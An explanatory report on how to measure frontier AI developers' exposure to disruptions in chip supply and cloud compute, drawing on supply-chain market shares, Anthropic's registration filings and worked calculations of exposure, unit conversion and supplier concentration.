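# Measuring how exposed frontier AI developers are to chip and cloud-compute disruptions

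## How chips and cloud capacity reach an AI developer

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train and run the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Both tasks require enormous amounts of calculation, which developers do on accelerators, chips designed for AI arithmetic. Data centres house these chips by the hundred thousand. This computing capacity is called compute. Analysts measure it in operations per second, megawatts of electricity or H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the hardware's peak speed.

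No developer makes all of this equipment. The chips pass through a few companies on their way to a data centre, and several developers rent the data centre from someone else. An earthquake, blockade, export ban or power failure that disrupts one of those companies can therefore reduce several developers' compute at once. A developer's exposure is the share of its compute that a specified disruption would remove over a specified period. Estimating it requires knowing who supplies whom and how long a stoppage takes to affect the data centre.

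### From a design to a working server

Nvidia designs accelerators but owns no factories to make them. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, which draws on data from 2024 and 2025, found that Nvidia held over 80% of the market for AI graphics processors (GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator). Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, put its share of the market for specialised AI chips above 90%. The OECD figure leaves out chips that large technology companies design for their own use. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, its long-standing engineering partner, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs Trainium with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute even when these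 in-house designs are counted. Chip designers also depend on suppliers of design software and ready-made circuit blocks. The OECD found that Cadence, Synopsys and Arm together account for more than 60% of the market for the software and 70% of the market for the circuit blocks.

The designer sends the finished layout to a foundry, which prints it onto silicon wafers. TSMC of Taiwan is the dominant foundry, with a record 72.5% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

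Those shares understate how much an AI developer depends on TSMC because they count chips for televisions and laptops along with accelerators, so 72.5% is the wrong figure for calculating that dependence. The accelerators in use in 2025 were made with the most advanced production processes, which the industry labels 5 nm to 3 nm, and Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of that production at about 90%. The figure for accelerators alone is higher still. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology, according to the OECD. That figure is two years old and is TSMC's claim about itself, but it covers the relevant product.

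Accelerators also need memory fast enough to keep up with their processors, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only three companies that make it. SK Hynix had more than half of the market in 2025, according to the OECD. Memory is now the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that its share of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on accelerator components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the processor's share stayed near 13 or 14%. These shares are a poor guide to dependence, though, because an accelerator can't work without both parts.

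Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's CoWoS process, the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which connects them far more densely than an ordinary package can. The leading companies in ordinary packaging, such as ASE and Amkor, play only a secondary role in this work, so TSMC both fabricates and packages the processors in most accelerators. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Using trade estimates, Epoch AI calculates that it grew from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Intel sells a rival process, EMIB, and Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) presents the cost and scarcity of CoWoS as an opportunity for EMIB.

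The foundry depends on its own suppliers. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Its competitors Nikon and Canon have no working equivalent, so every maker of advanced accelerators buys from ASML. ASML itself relies on specialists, including a subsidiary of the German optics firm Carl Zeiss in which ASML owns 24.9%, according to the OECD. Japanese companies are prominent in materials. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO make silicon wafers, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and JSR make the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography. Each finished package sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board made by firms such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan. Substrates usually contain an insulating film from the Japanese food and chemicals group Ajinomoto.

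Assemblers then mount the accelerators in servers and the servers in racks, along with ordinary processors, network switches, power supplies and cooling. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this work. Market shares are harder to establish for this step than for chips, and the fullest public tally of accelerator components, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), does not extend beyond the chip. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (December 2026) reports that Broadcom has named optical components and printed circuit boards as limits on supply. A shortage of either can delay finished hardware even when the chips are ready.

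The servers go into data centres, whose ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In the world cloud market as a whole, the three largest sellers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) have a combined share of over 60% according to the OECD, and nearly three-quarters according to Gambacorta and Shreeti. The 71% is the better measure of who holds the hardware that AI needs, because the cloud figures include web hosting and office software and leave out Meta, which owns a huge number of chips but doesn't sell cloud services. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda sell AI compute and little else.

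### Renting, owning and designing

At the last step, from data centre to developer, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while Google and Meta own most of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Most of this capacity is Nvidia chips that OpenAI rents on long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100 equivalents, in a mix of Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips. Google owned about five million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and Meta owned 2.3 million.

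The company that owns the chips is not always the one that uses them. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as business users of Google's own models. Its research arm, Google DeepMind, may have had slightly under half of the company's total, and Epoch AI cannot tell whether that was more than OpenAI had. Meta rents compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in addition to the compute it owns. xAI, now part of SpaceX, leases its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a competitor, and Epoch AI's list of the largest sites therefore gives owners and users in separate columns. A measure of exposure has to assign compute to the company that uses it, because a power failure at Colossus 1 would deprive Anthropic of compute, while xAI would lose rent.

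Even the total compute a developer uses is hard to define exactly, because Microsoft and Amazon also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own machines and sell access to their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting this capacity would add roughly 25% to either developer's compute, although neither developer controls it. An analyst can include or exclude it, but must do the same for both the compute lost and the total.

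A developer that owns its data centres doesn't depend on a cloud provider that could withdraw capacity or give priority to another customer, though its own buildings can still lose power. A developer that designs its own accelerators can also do without Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead in compute to its TPUs. But both kinds of developer still depend on a foundry. TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and all of these chips need HBM from the same three manufacturers. Anthropic's mixture of chips therefore protects it well against a design fault at Nvidia but hardly at all against a halt at TSMC, and a count of chip brands would miss this shared dependence.

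### Exposure, disruption and bottleneck

Writers on AI supply often confuse disruptions, bottlenecks and exposure. A disruption is an event that cuts the output of one or more suppliers. A bottleneck is a condition in which a shortage of one input limits total output, and it can last for years even when every factory is working perfectly. Exposure is a number specific to one developer, one disruption and one period.

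A small calculation separates the first two. Accelerators need their inputs in fixed proportions, so the scarcest input sets the output:

output = min(*W*, *M*, *P*)

where *W*, *M* and *P* are the numbers of accelerators for which the available wafers, memory and packaging would suffice. Suppose that one quarter's supplies are enough for 1.2 million accelerators in wafers, 1.0 million in memory and 1.1 million in packaging. Output is 1.0 million, and memory is the bottleneck. If a fire now destroys 10% of the wafers, enough remain for 1.08 million accelerators and output does not change. That is a disruption with no effect on anyone's compute. If the fire destroys 30%, wafers suffice for only 840,000, output falls by 16% and wafers have become the bottleneck. A loss of 10% at the memory makers would have cut output by the full 10%, since memory had no slack to absorb it.

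The actual bottleneck has moved in this way at least once. From late 2024 to early 2025 it was packaging, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC's expansion eased the packaging shortage, and memory became the bottleneck during 2025, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 account. All three memory makers had effectively sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to continue through 2027.

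Advanced wafers were less of a constraint in those years because most went into phones, personal computers and other products. A chip designer that needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. (Epoch's explorer gives a lower figure for packaging, 80–85% after the shortage eased.)

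That cushion shrank in 2026. AI chips kept TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines full in the second quarter, according to TrendForce figures in the Taiwanese news report *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026). In July, Nvidia and other chip designers were still short of both advanced wafers and CoWoS capacity, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026). That same month, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). This seems to conflict with the account that the packaging shortage had already eased. Demand may have caught up with the new capacity, or several inputs may have been about equally scarce, so that each supplier saw its own as the limit. The public figures are not enough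 to tell which explanation is right.

The shortage came from demand growing faster than supply, not from a disruption. TSMC's revenue rose 12% in the second quarter, to $40.2 billion, and according to TrendForce, both its shipments and its average prices rose. TSMC also raised its investment budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion. In October, Wei said that the gap between demand and supply was still large, that customers kept raising their requests, and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to a report in the Chinese business press (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). According to the December report in EconoTimes, wafer and packaging supply will be under pressure through 2027 and 2028.

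Dependence on a supplier can also be nearly total when that supplier is not a bottleneck. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said on the company's July call that it works with its toolmakers well in advance and foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. By that account, ASML's machines did not limit accelerator output in 2026, but no other company can supply them. Someone looking only for current shortages would therefore overlook ASML, even though it is among the hardest suppliers to replace.

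A disruption is harder to absorb during a bottleneck. When production lines everywhere are full, no idle factory can make up for one that stops, and customers have little inventory to draw on. The tight supply of 2026 probably made every developer more exposed to the next disruption, although it was not a disruption itself.

### Compute running now and compute still to come

Every estimate of exposure has to state whether a disruption affects installed compute, the chips already running in data centres, or incoming compute, the chips yet to arrive. If TSMC stopped production tonight, AI models would run as before tomorrow because their chips are already installed, but developers would lose the accelerators that tonight's wafers would have become some months later. If a cloud region (a group of neighbouring data centres that a provider operates together) failed tonight, the developers using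 it would lose service within minutes and regain it when the power or network returned.

Many chips have left the factory but are not yet running in a data centre. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold accelerators equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of those were running if a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if it takes two. Between a fifth and two-fifths of everything sold was therefore still in transit or awaiting installation. This stock delays the effect of a factory halt. Counting all chips sold as running also overstates installed compute considerably.

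AI compute is growing so fast that a pause in deliveries would matter soon, whereas in a slow-growing industry it would matter little for a year or two. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the compute sold by the end of that year was less than a year old. OpenAI went from about 400,000 H100 equivalents to 1.7 million, so about three-quarters of its compute was new. Quarterly additions are themselves growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. A developer that plans on this growth loses a great deal when it stops, even if everything it already runs keeps working.

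Exposure can be written to cover both cases:

exposure = 1 − (compute with the disruption ÷ compute without it)

with both quantities added up over the same period. Take an invented developer that runs 1 million H100 equivalents in the first quarter of a year and adds 250,000 at the start of each later quarter. In one scenario, a cloud region that holds 30% of its compute fails for the first week of the year. In the other, the foundry that makes all of its chips halts for the whole first quarter, and a wafer takes two quarters to become running compute. The addition due at the start of the third quarter then never arrives, and the developer stays 250,000 behind its plan for the rest of the year.

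| Period over which exposure is measured | Cloud region fails for one week | Foundry halts for one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 30% | 0% |
| First quarter | 2.3% | 0% |
| Third quarter | 0% | 16.7% |
| Whole year | 0.4% | 9.1% |

Without either disruption, the developer would have had 1.0, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 million H100 equivalents in the four quarters, which sum to 5.5 million. The foundry halt removes 250,000 in each of the last two quarters, or 0.5 million in total, which is 9.1% of that sum. The cloud failure removes 300,000 for one week out of 52. Over the first week, the cloud region appears to be the developer's greatest danger and the foundry appears to pose none, but over the year the foundry halt removes more than twenty times as much compute as the cloud failure.

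These percentages rest on three simplifying assumptions: the foundry never makes up its lost production, nobody holds spare chips, and the developer cannot move work out of the failed region. Relaxing any of them lowers the percentages. The percentages also measure lost compute, not the harm that results. Losing 30% of compute for a week may cut off paying users, while running 17% below plan for a quarter may delay the next model without users noticing.

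Some disruptions, such as a cloud provider ending a contract, take away both the chips a developer is using and any more it had been promised. Disruptions at the far end of the supply chain take longer to affect developers than either scenario in the table. If ASML stopped deliveries, TSMC could keep making chips with its existing machines for as long as it could maintain them. New factories would open late or half-equipped, and only later would data centres receive fewer chips.

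## Listing a developer's suppliers from public records

To calculate a developer's exposure, an analyst first needs a list of its suppliers, with how much each supplies and for how long. Developers don't publish such lists, so the analyst has to assemble one from the developer's securities filings, its suppliers' filings, announcements by either side, and outside estimates such as Epoch AI's data on chips and data centres. The dataset of AI supply relationships by Cen and colleagues can provide an initial list of names.

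These records are best read in order of the penalty for getting them wrong, starting with securities filings, then press releases, then outside estimates. A company that sells shares in the United States on a false registration statement is liable to the people who bought them. A press release can quote the largest sum a contract might reach, and an outside estimator has to infer what the companies withhold. Press releases and outside estimates are still necessary because they often give the megawatts, chip types and sites that filings omit.

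Each entry should give the supplier's name, what it does and the amount it supplies. For example, several companies are involved in the Lake Mariner data centre, one of five that Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced through partners' disclosures. TeraWulf is building it and will own it. Fluidstack will rent it and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google will cover part of the rent if Fluidstack stops paying. Another company, financed by outside lenders, buys the TPU systems for this programme and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom supports most of that company's debt. An analyst who wrote down only "Google" would miss TeraWulf, whose building could lose power. The entry should also record the document's date, the contract's start and end dates, the unit the source used for the amount, and whether the amount is a minimum, a ceiling or an estimate.

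### What US filings must contain

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a company to file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, before it first sells shares to the public. Listed companies then file annual and quarterly reports, and a Form 8-K after certain significant events. Rules on purchase obligations, material contracts and large customers determine how much of a supply chain appears in these documents.

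The SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company to describe its material cash requirements from known contracts, including purchase obligations. Until 2021 the regulation also required a standard table of obligations by year. Companies now choose their own layout, which makes filings harder to compare. Accounting standards also require a company to disclose totals for certain long-term purchases it cannot cancel and for significant leases it has signed that have not yet begun. None of these rules requires a company to give chip counts, megawatts or unit prices.

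Item 601(b)(10) of the same regulation requires companies to file their material contracts as exhibits, though they may redact terms that are immaterial and that they treat as confidential. Contracts made in the ordinary course of business are exempt unless the company is "substantially dependent" on them, for example because one contract covers most of what it buys. Deciding which contracts must be filed takes judgement, and the SEC's staff sometimes question a company's decision. In May 2026 they asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing its compute agreement with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis by Cape Fear Advisors that compares different companies' filings about the same deals.

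The rule on large customers is the most useful one for reading suppliers' accounts. A company must disclose when a single customer provides at least a tenth of its revenue, and how much, but it need not name the customer. The international standards that TSMC and Samsung follow have the same threshold and exemption. Developers, however, have no fixed percentage above which they must list a supplier. They describe their dependence on suppliers only as far as they consider it material.

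### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic filed its Form S-1 on 26 October 2026 and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November. Quoting the amendment, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives total purchase and lease commitments of about $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure. (A second amendment, on 10 November, raised the total to $900.9 billion.)

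The table below separates the largest amounts by type. The cloud minimums and their terms come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which took them from the amendment. The SpaceX ceiling and the estimate for further TPU capacity come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and the chip rent comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Both of these articles used the October version.

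| Supplier or programme | Amount | Type of figure | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Minimum | April 2026 – July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | Minimum | May 2026 – April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Minimum | November 2026 – June 2033 | $6.7 billion |
| SpaceX | $120.5 billion | Ceiling | Into 2029 | $37 billion at full delivery |
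| Chip leases for Anthropic's own data-centre programme | $125.2 billion | Rent, excluding interest | Five years | $25 billion |
| Further TPU capacity | $125–150 billion | Estimate, outside the table of obligations | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated |

These readings of the filing agree where they overlap. Rijo and Sean both give $121.3 billion for Google. Zinner gives the same amounts for Amazon and Microsoft but a lower one for Google, $114.5 billion, which Rijo confirms was the October figure.

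Anthropic must pay for its minimum commitments whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, with some exceptions. Under its own data-centre programme, Anthropic Direct, it leases chips directly and houses them in dedicated buildings that partners run for it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes this strategy as committing to the building early and the chips later. Anthropic leaves the TPU estimate in the table out of its contractual commitments because the amount depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver and at what price.

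The filing also lists four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and AMD's GPUs. An analyst can use these chip names to extend the supplier list to TSMC and the memory makers, which contract with the chip designers rather than with Anthropic.

### Why the amounts cannot simply be added

The first five rows of the table sum to $521.9 billion, and adding the TPU estimate brings the total to between $647 billion and $672 billion. Neither total measures what Anthropic must pay or will receive.

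One problem is adding minimums to ceilings. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic had pledged "at least $389.9 billion" to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. That total is the sum of the October minimums for the three cloud providers, $269.4 billion, and the SpaceX ceiling of $120.5 billion, so "at least" is wrong. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If both ended at the first opportunity, Anthropic would be out of them by the end of May 2027 and would have paid less than $19 billion from December 2026 onward, at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month.

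Leases create a different problem, because separate contracts for chips and for the building that houses them can cover the same compute. Epoch AI found financing for more than 1 GW of TPU systems for Anthropic and for 1.43 GW of data centres to house them. The two sums of money can be added, but adding the gigawatts would give more than 2.4 GW of compute when the buildings can hold only 1.43 GW. The same chips can also appear as a loan. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) describes notes through which Broadcom finances Anthropic's chip rent, and an analyst who added the notes to the rent would count that hardware twice.

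Even the filing's own totals overlap, according to Global Data Center Hub. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion in fixed or minimum purchase commitments and $321.4 billion in leases not yet begun. Agreements after that date added about $245 billion in minimum obligations. Journalists reading the October filing arrived at $475 billion, $542–567 billion or $750 billion, depending on which of these figures they combined. Forlini also dated commitments of $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but the purchase commitments and unstarted leases that Global Data Center Hub took from the filing for that date came to only about $105 billion. An analyst should copy the filing's wording and date beside every number.

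Some commitments may never turn into compute. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Anthropic, Amended* that about $213.8 billion (24%) of the $895.4 billion in commitments is in arrangements that one party can already terminate or that depend on conditions such as the supplier's ability to raise money. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. These amounts belong on the list, but in a separate column from compute that a supplier has already financed and housed.

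EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the payment schedule from the second amendment. Of the total, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The other half comes later, in payments that run to 2045. Most of the money is therefore for future compute, some of it on chips that nobody has designed yet, so an analyst can learn very little from the total about how much compute is already installed.

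Suppliers also rank differently by yearly rate than by total. SpaceX and Google have almost equal totals, but at full delivery SpaceX would receive $37 billion a year, more than the three clouds' average annual minimums combined ($34 billion). According to its third-quarter accounts, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter. About half of that, $5.0 billion, went on short-term commitments, which a ranking by long-term minimums would barely count.

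### Finding a developer in its suppliers' accounts

Anthropic does not name the provider of that short-term compute. In the same quarter, SpaceX received $5,028 million, 34.5% of its revenue, from a company its accounts call only Customer B. Bloomberg reported in October that Customer B is Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors points out that this sum nearly matches the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute, but draws no conclusion beyond Bloomberg's report. Bloomberg's identification seems very likely to be right, since SpaceX's prospectus had already named Anthropic as the customer for its Colossus data centres. It is less certain that all of Anthropic's $5.0 billion went to SpaceX.

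Anthropic's payments are large enough to meet the one-tenth rule's threshold at SpaceX but not at Amazon. SpaceX's revenue for the quarter was about $14.6 billion, so any customer paying $1.5 billion crosses the threshold. Amazon's 2024 revenue, which includes its retail business, was $638 billion. A customer would have to pay Amazon nearly $64 billion a year to reach the threshold, almost six times Anthropic's average minimum. Large contracts with large suppliers are therefore easy to miss, even though those suppliers often matter most.

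Such contracts appear instead in the supplier's backlog, which is contracted revenue it has yet to earn. Accounting standards require suppliers to disclose the total (formally, "remaining performance obligations") but not the customers' names. Before Anthropic filed, Google's cloud backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars included its contract with Anthropic, but Google didn't name the company, as Cape Fear Advisors noted. In September 2025, Oracle reported that its backlog had jumped to $455 billion, and The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI accounted for about $300 billion in contracts. Suppliers can choose to disclose more, as Microsoft did in January 2026 when it told investors that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog.

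Once the buyer has filed, an analyst can calculate its share of a supplier's backlog. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110.0 billion minimum equals about 19% of Amazon's cloud backlog, which was roughly $578 billion at the end of September. The true share is probably a little lower, because the contract began in May and Amazon had delivered some of the capacity by the end of September. This share measures how much Amazon's cloud business depends on Anthropic. Measuring how much Anthropic depends on Amazon requires dividing the compute Amazon provides by Anthropic's total compute, which backlogs don't show.

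Searching the SEC's database for a developer's name can reveal suppliers, but it also returns many irrelevant filings. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, overwhelmingly from investment funds. TeraWulf's filing on a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky was among the useful ones. The search also misses some suppliers. CoreWeave issued a press release about a multi-year agreement with Anthropic, reportedly worth about $6.8 billion, but none of its 2026 filings up to July named Anthropic. Broadcom filed its guarantee for Anthropic's TPU financing but described the beneficiary as "a customer", although the accompanying announcement named Anthropic. Matching dates and amounts between a company's press releases and its filings can recover names that a text search misses.

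### How far to trust an announcement

Companies face few rules about which contract terms to put in a press release, and they often choose the unit that sounds largest. Anthropic's funding announcement, republished by the Singaporean investor GIC, lists up to five gigawatts from Amazon and five gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, but gives no gigawatt figure for SpaceX. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the Google and Broadcom agreement of April 2026 came with no dollar figure.

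Anthropic's filing provides a check on earlier figures for its cloud commitments. Anthropic announced a $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud in November 2025, but the minimum in the filing is $44.9 billion. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* listed a commitment to Amazon of more than $100 billion over ten years, close to the filed $110.0 billion. Press reports put the Google contract at $200 billion over five years, whereas the October filing had a minimum of $114.5 billion over a little more than seven. Zinner cautions that the two Google figures may not cover the same agreements, and the Microsoft contract may have grown since its announcement. Subject to those caveats, the earlier figures ranged from a third below the filed minimums to 75% above them.

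### OpenAI, Google and other developers

Similar errors are likely in any list for OpenAI, which has not published a registration statement. Michael Parekh wrote in October 2026, in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, that OpenAI's share sale was expected in 2027. For now, most of what outsiders know about its contracts comes from its partners. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of its cloud services. Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract the following month, and CoreWeave put the value of its OpenAI contracts at about $22.4 billion. With Oracle's reported $300 billion, these form the core of a supplier list as it stood in late 2025. OpenAI also announced 6 GW of AMD chips and 10 GW of accelerators designed with Broadcom. Those chips need data centres to run in, so adding their gigawatts to the cloud contracts risks the same double counting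 as with Anthropic's TPUs and buildings.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 offer a rare check on what it actually bought. The journalist Ed Zitron published figures from them, which the Financial Times verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors, payments to Microsoft made up about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs. Not all of that money bought compute, because OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue. Even so, the accounts show that OpenAI depended heavily on one cloud in 2025, although the contracts announced that year show it was moving to several. Analysts should therefore start from the payments when measuring exposure to a sudden cloud failure, and from the contracts when measuring exposure to late deliveries.

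There is no public contract for the computing Google's AI researchers use, because the data centres belong to the same company and consolidated accounts cancel out transactions within a group. Google's parent, Alphabet, reports total capital spending and purchase commitments but does not split them between Google's own models and its cloud customers. The useful part of Google's supplier list therefore starts one level up the supply chain, with Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers. The quantities come mostly from outsiders such as Epoch AI, whose total for Google includes compute for its cloud customers.

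Meta owns most of its compute, but CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Meta had committed to pay it up to $14.2 billion through 2031. xAI's compute now appears within SpaceX's accounts, and an analyst has to separate the capacity xAI uses from the capacity leased to Anthropic.

### Converting dollars, gigawatts and chips into one unit

Once the list is complete, its entries will be in dollars, gigawatts and chips, and a share of compute requires one unit. Two divisions and a multiplication turn a contract's value into H100 equivalents:

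annual payment = contract value ÷ years

capacity in megawatts = annual payment ÷ price per megawatt per year

H100 equivalents = capacity in megawatts × H100 equivalents per megawatt

22V Research (2026), which advises investors, puts recent deals by the cloud firms Nscale and Lambda at about $16 million per megawatt per year, and a building with power but no chips at $2 million. Anthropic's TPU lease implies a lower price. Its financing of $34.5 billion for roughly 1 GW, spread over five years, comes to $6.9 million per megawatt per year. Adding the building brings this to about $9 million, before interest, electricity and operating costs. A middle value of $12 million could therefore be off by a factor of about 1.33 in either direction. The last step is to convert megawatts to H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 GW and 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025,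 which implies about 900 H100 equivalents per megawatt.

Take Microsoft's minimum of $6.7 billion a year. At $12 million per megawatt it buys about 560 megawatts, or 500,000 H100 equivalents. Suppose the figure of 900 per megawatt is uncertain by a factor of 1.25. If the two errors are independent, they combine as

total factor = exp √((ln 1.33)² + (ln 1.25)²) ≈ 1.44

so the answer lies roughly between 350,000 and 720,000. If both errors ran in the same direction, the range would widen to between 300,000 and 830,000. The figure of 900 is also tied to the chips of 2025. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so it probably understates what a megawatt will provide in 2028.

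Even before conversion, gigawatt figures aren't always comparable. Some companies count only the power that reaches the computing equipment, while others count the whole site including cooling, which gives a figure higher by a tenth or more. Construction costs aren't a reliable guide to capacity either. Across the five data centres that Epoch AI examined, debt ranged from $7.7 million to $13.3 million per megawatt, partly because developers may have paid different shares of the cost themselves.

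Conversion can also show that two entries describe different things. The minimum payment to Amazon averages $11.0 billion a year, and the announced capacity is up to 5 GW. At the full 5 GW, that is $2.2 million per megawatt per year, about the price of a building without any chips. The contract cannot plausibly provide 5 GW of working accelerators for ten years at that price. An analyst should treat the filing's minimum payment and the announced capacity, which Anthropic might reach only late in the contract, as the two ends of a range. Dividing a contract evenly across its years causes a related error, since payments usually start small. The long-term commitments in the amendment's payment table come to $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

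Measuring exposure as a share removes part of this uncertainty. If every supplier charged the same price per megawatt, an error in that price would change all the capacity estimates by the same proportion, so the shares would stay the same. Differences between suppliers' prices, however, do affect the shares. Based on the yearly figures in the table above, excluding the chip leases, SpaceX would receive 52% of Anthropic's payments to the four cloud suppliers. But Anthropic states that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. If SpaceX charged twice as much per unit as the other three, it would provide only 35% of the compute.

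## Measuring how concentrated the suppliers are

Once an analyst knows each supplier's share of a developer's compute, one number can summarise how unevenly the developer has spread its purchases. The usual choice is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Each *s* is one supplier's share, written as a fraction, and the shares add up to 1. A developer with a single supplier has an index of 1. With *n* suppliers of equal size the index is 1/*n*, so the reciprocal, 1/*H*, gives the effective number of suppliers, which is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index. Squaring the shares gives large suppliers disproportionate weight. A supplier with a 40% share adds 0.16 to the index, while one with a 4% share adds 0.0016.

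Anthropic's minimum commitments to three cloud providers, from its amended registration statement, make a convenient first case. Google's $121.3 billion, Amazon's $110.0 billion and Microsoft's $44.9 billion are 43.9%, 39.8% and 16.3% of the $276.2 billion total:

*H* = 0.439² + 0.398² + 0.163² ≈ 0.38

1 ÷ *H* ≈ 2.6

By this measure, Anthropic's three clouds are equivalent to about 2.6 clouds with equal shares. Small corrections to the amounts barely change the index. For example, using Google's lower minimum from the October filing changes it only in the third decimal place.

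Competition authorities write shares as percentages, so their version of the index runs up to 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, or 0.18 on the scale used here. That threshold doesn't help with a single buyer, because a company with five or fewer suppliers always has an index of at least 0.20. Any developer that rents from only a few clouds would therefore count as highly concentrated.

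The index does have an exact meaning for risk. Suppose each supplier has the same probability *p* of failing completely during a year, and the failures are independent. The average share of compute lost is then *p*, however the developer divides its purchases. Only the spread around that average depends on the division:

variance of the share lost = *p*(1 − *p*) × *H*

With *p* at 2%, a developer loses 2% of its compute on average, whether it has one supplier, three or ten. The standard deviation of the loss is 14 percentage points with one supplier, 8.6 with Anthropic's three clouds and 4.4 with ten suppliers that have equal shares. Dividing purchases among more suppliers makes a total loss less likely but a partial loss more likely.

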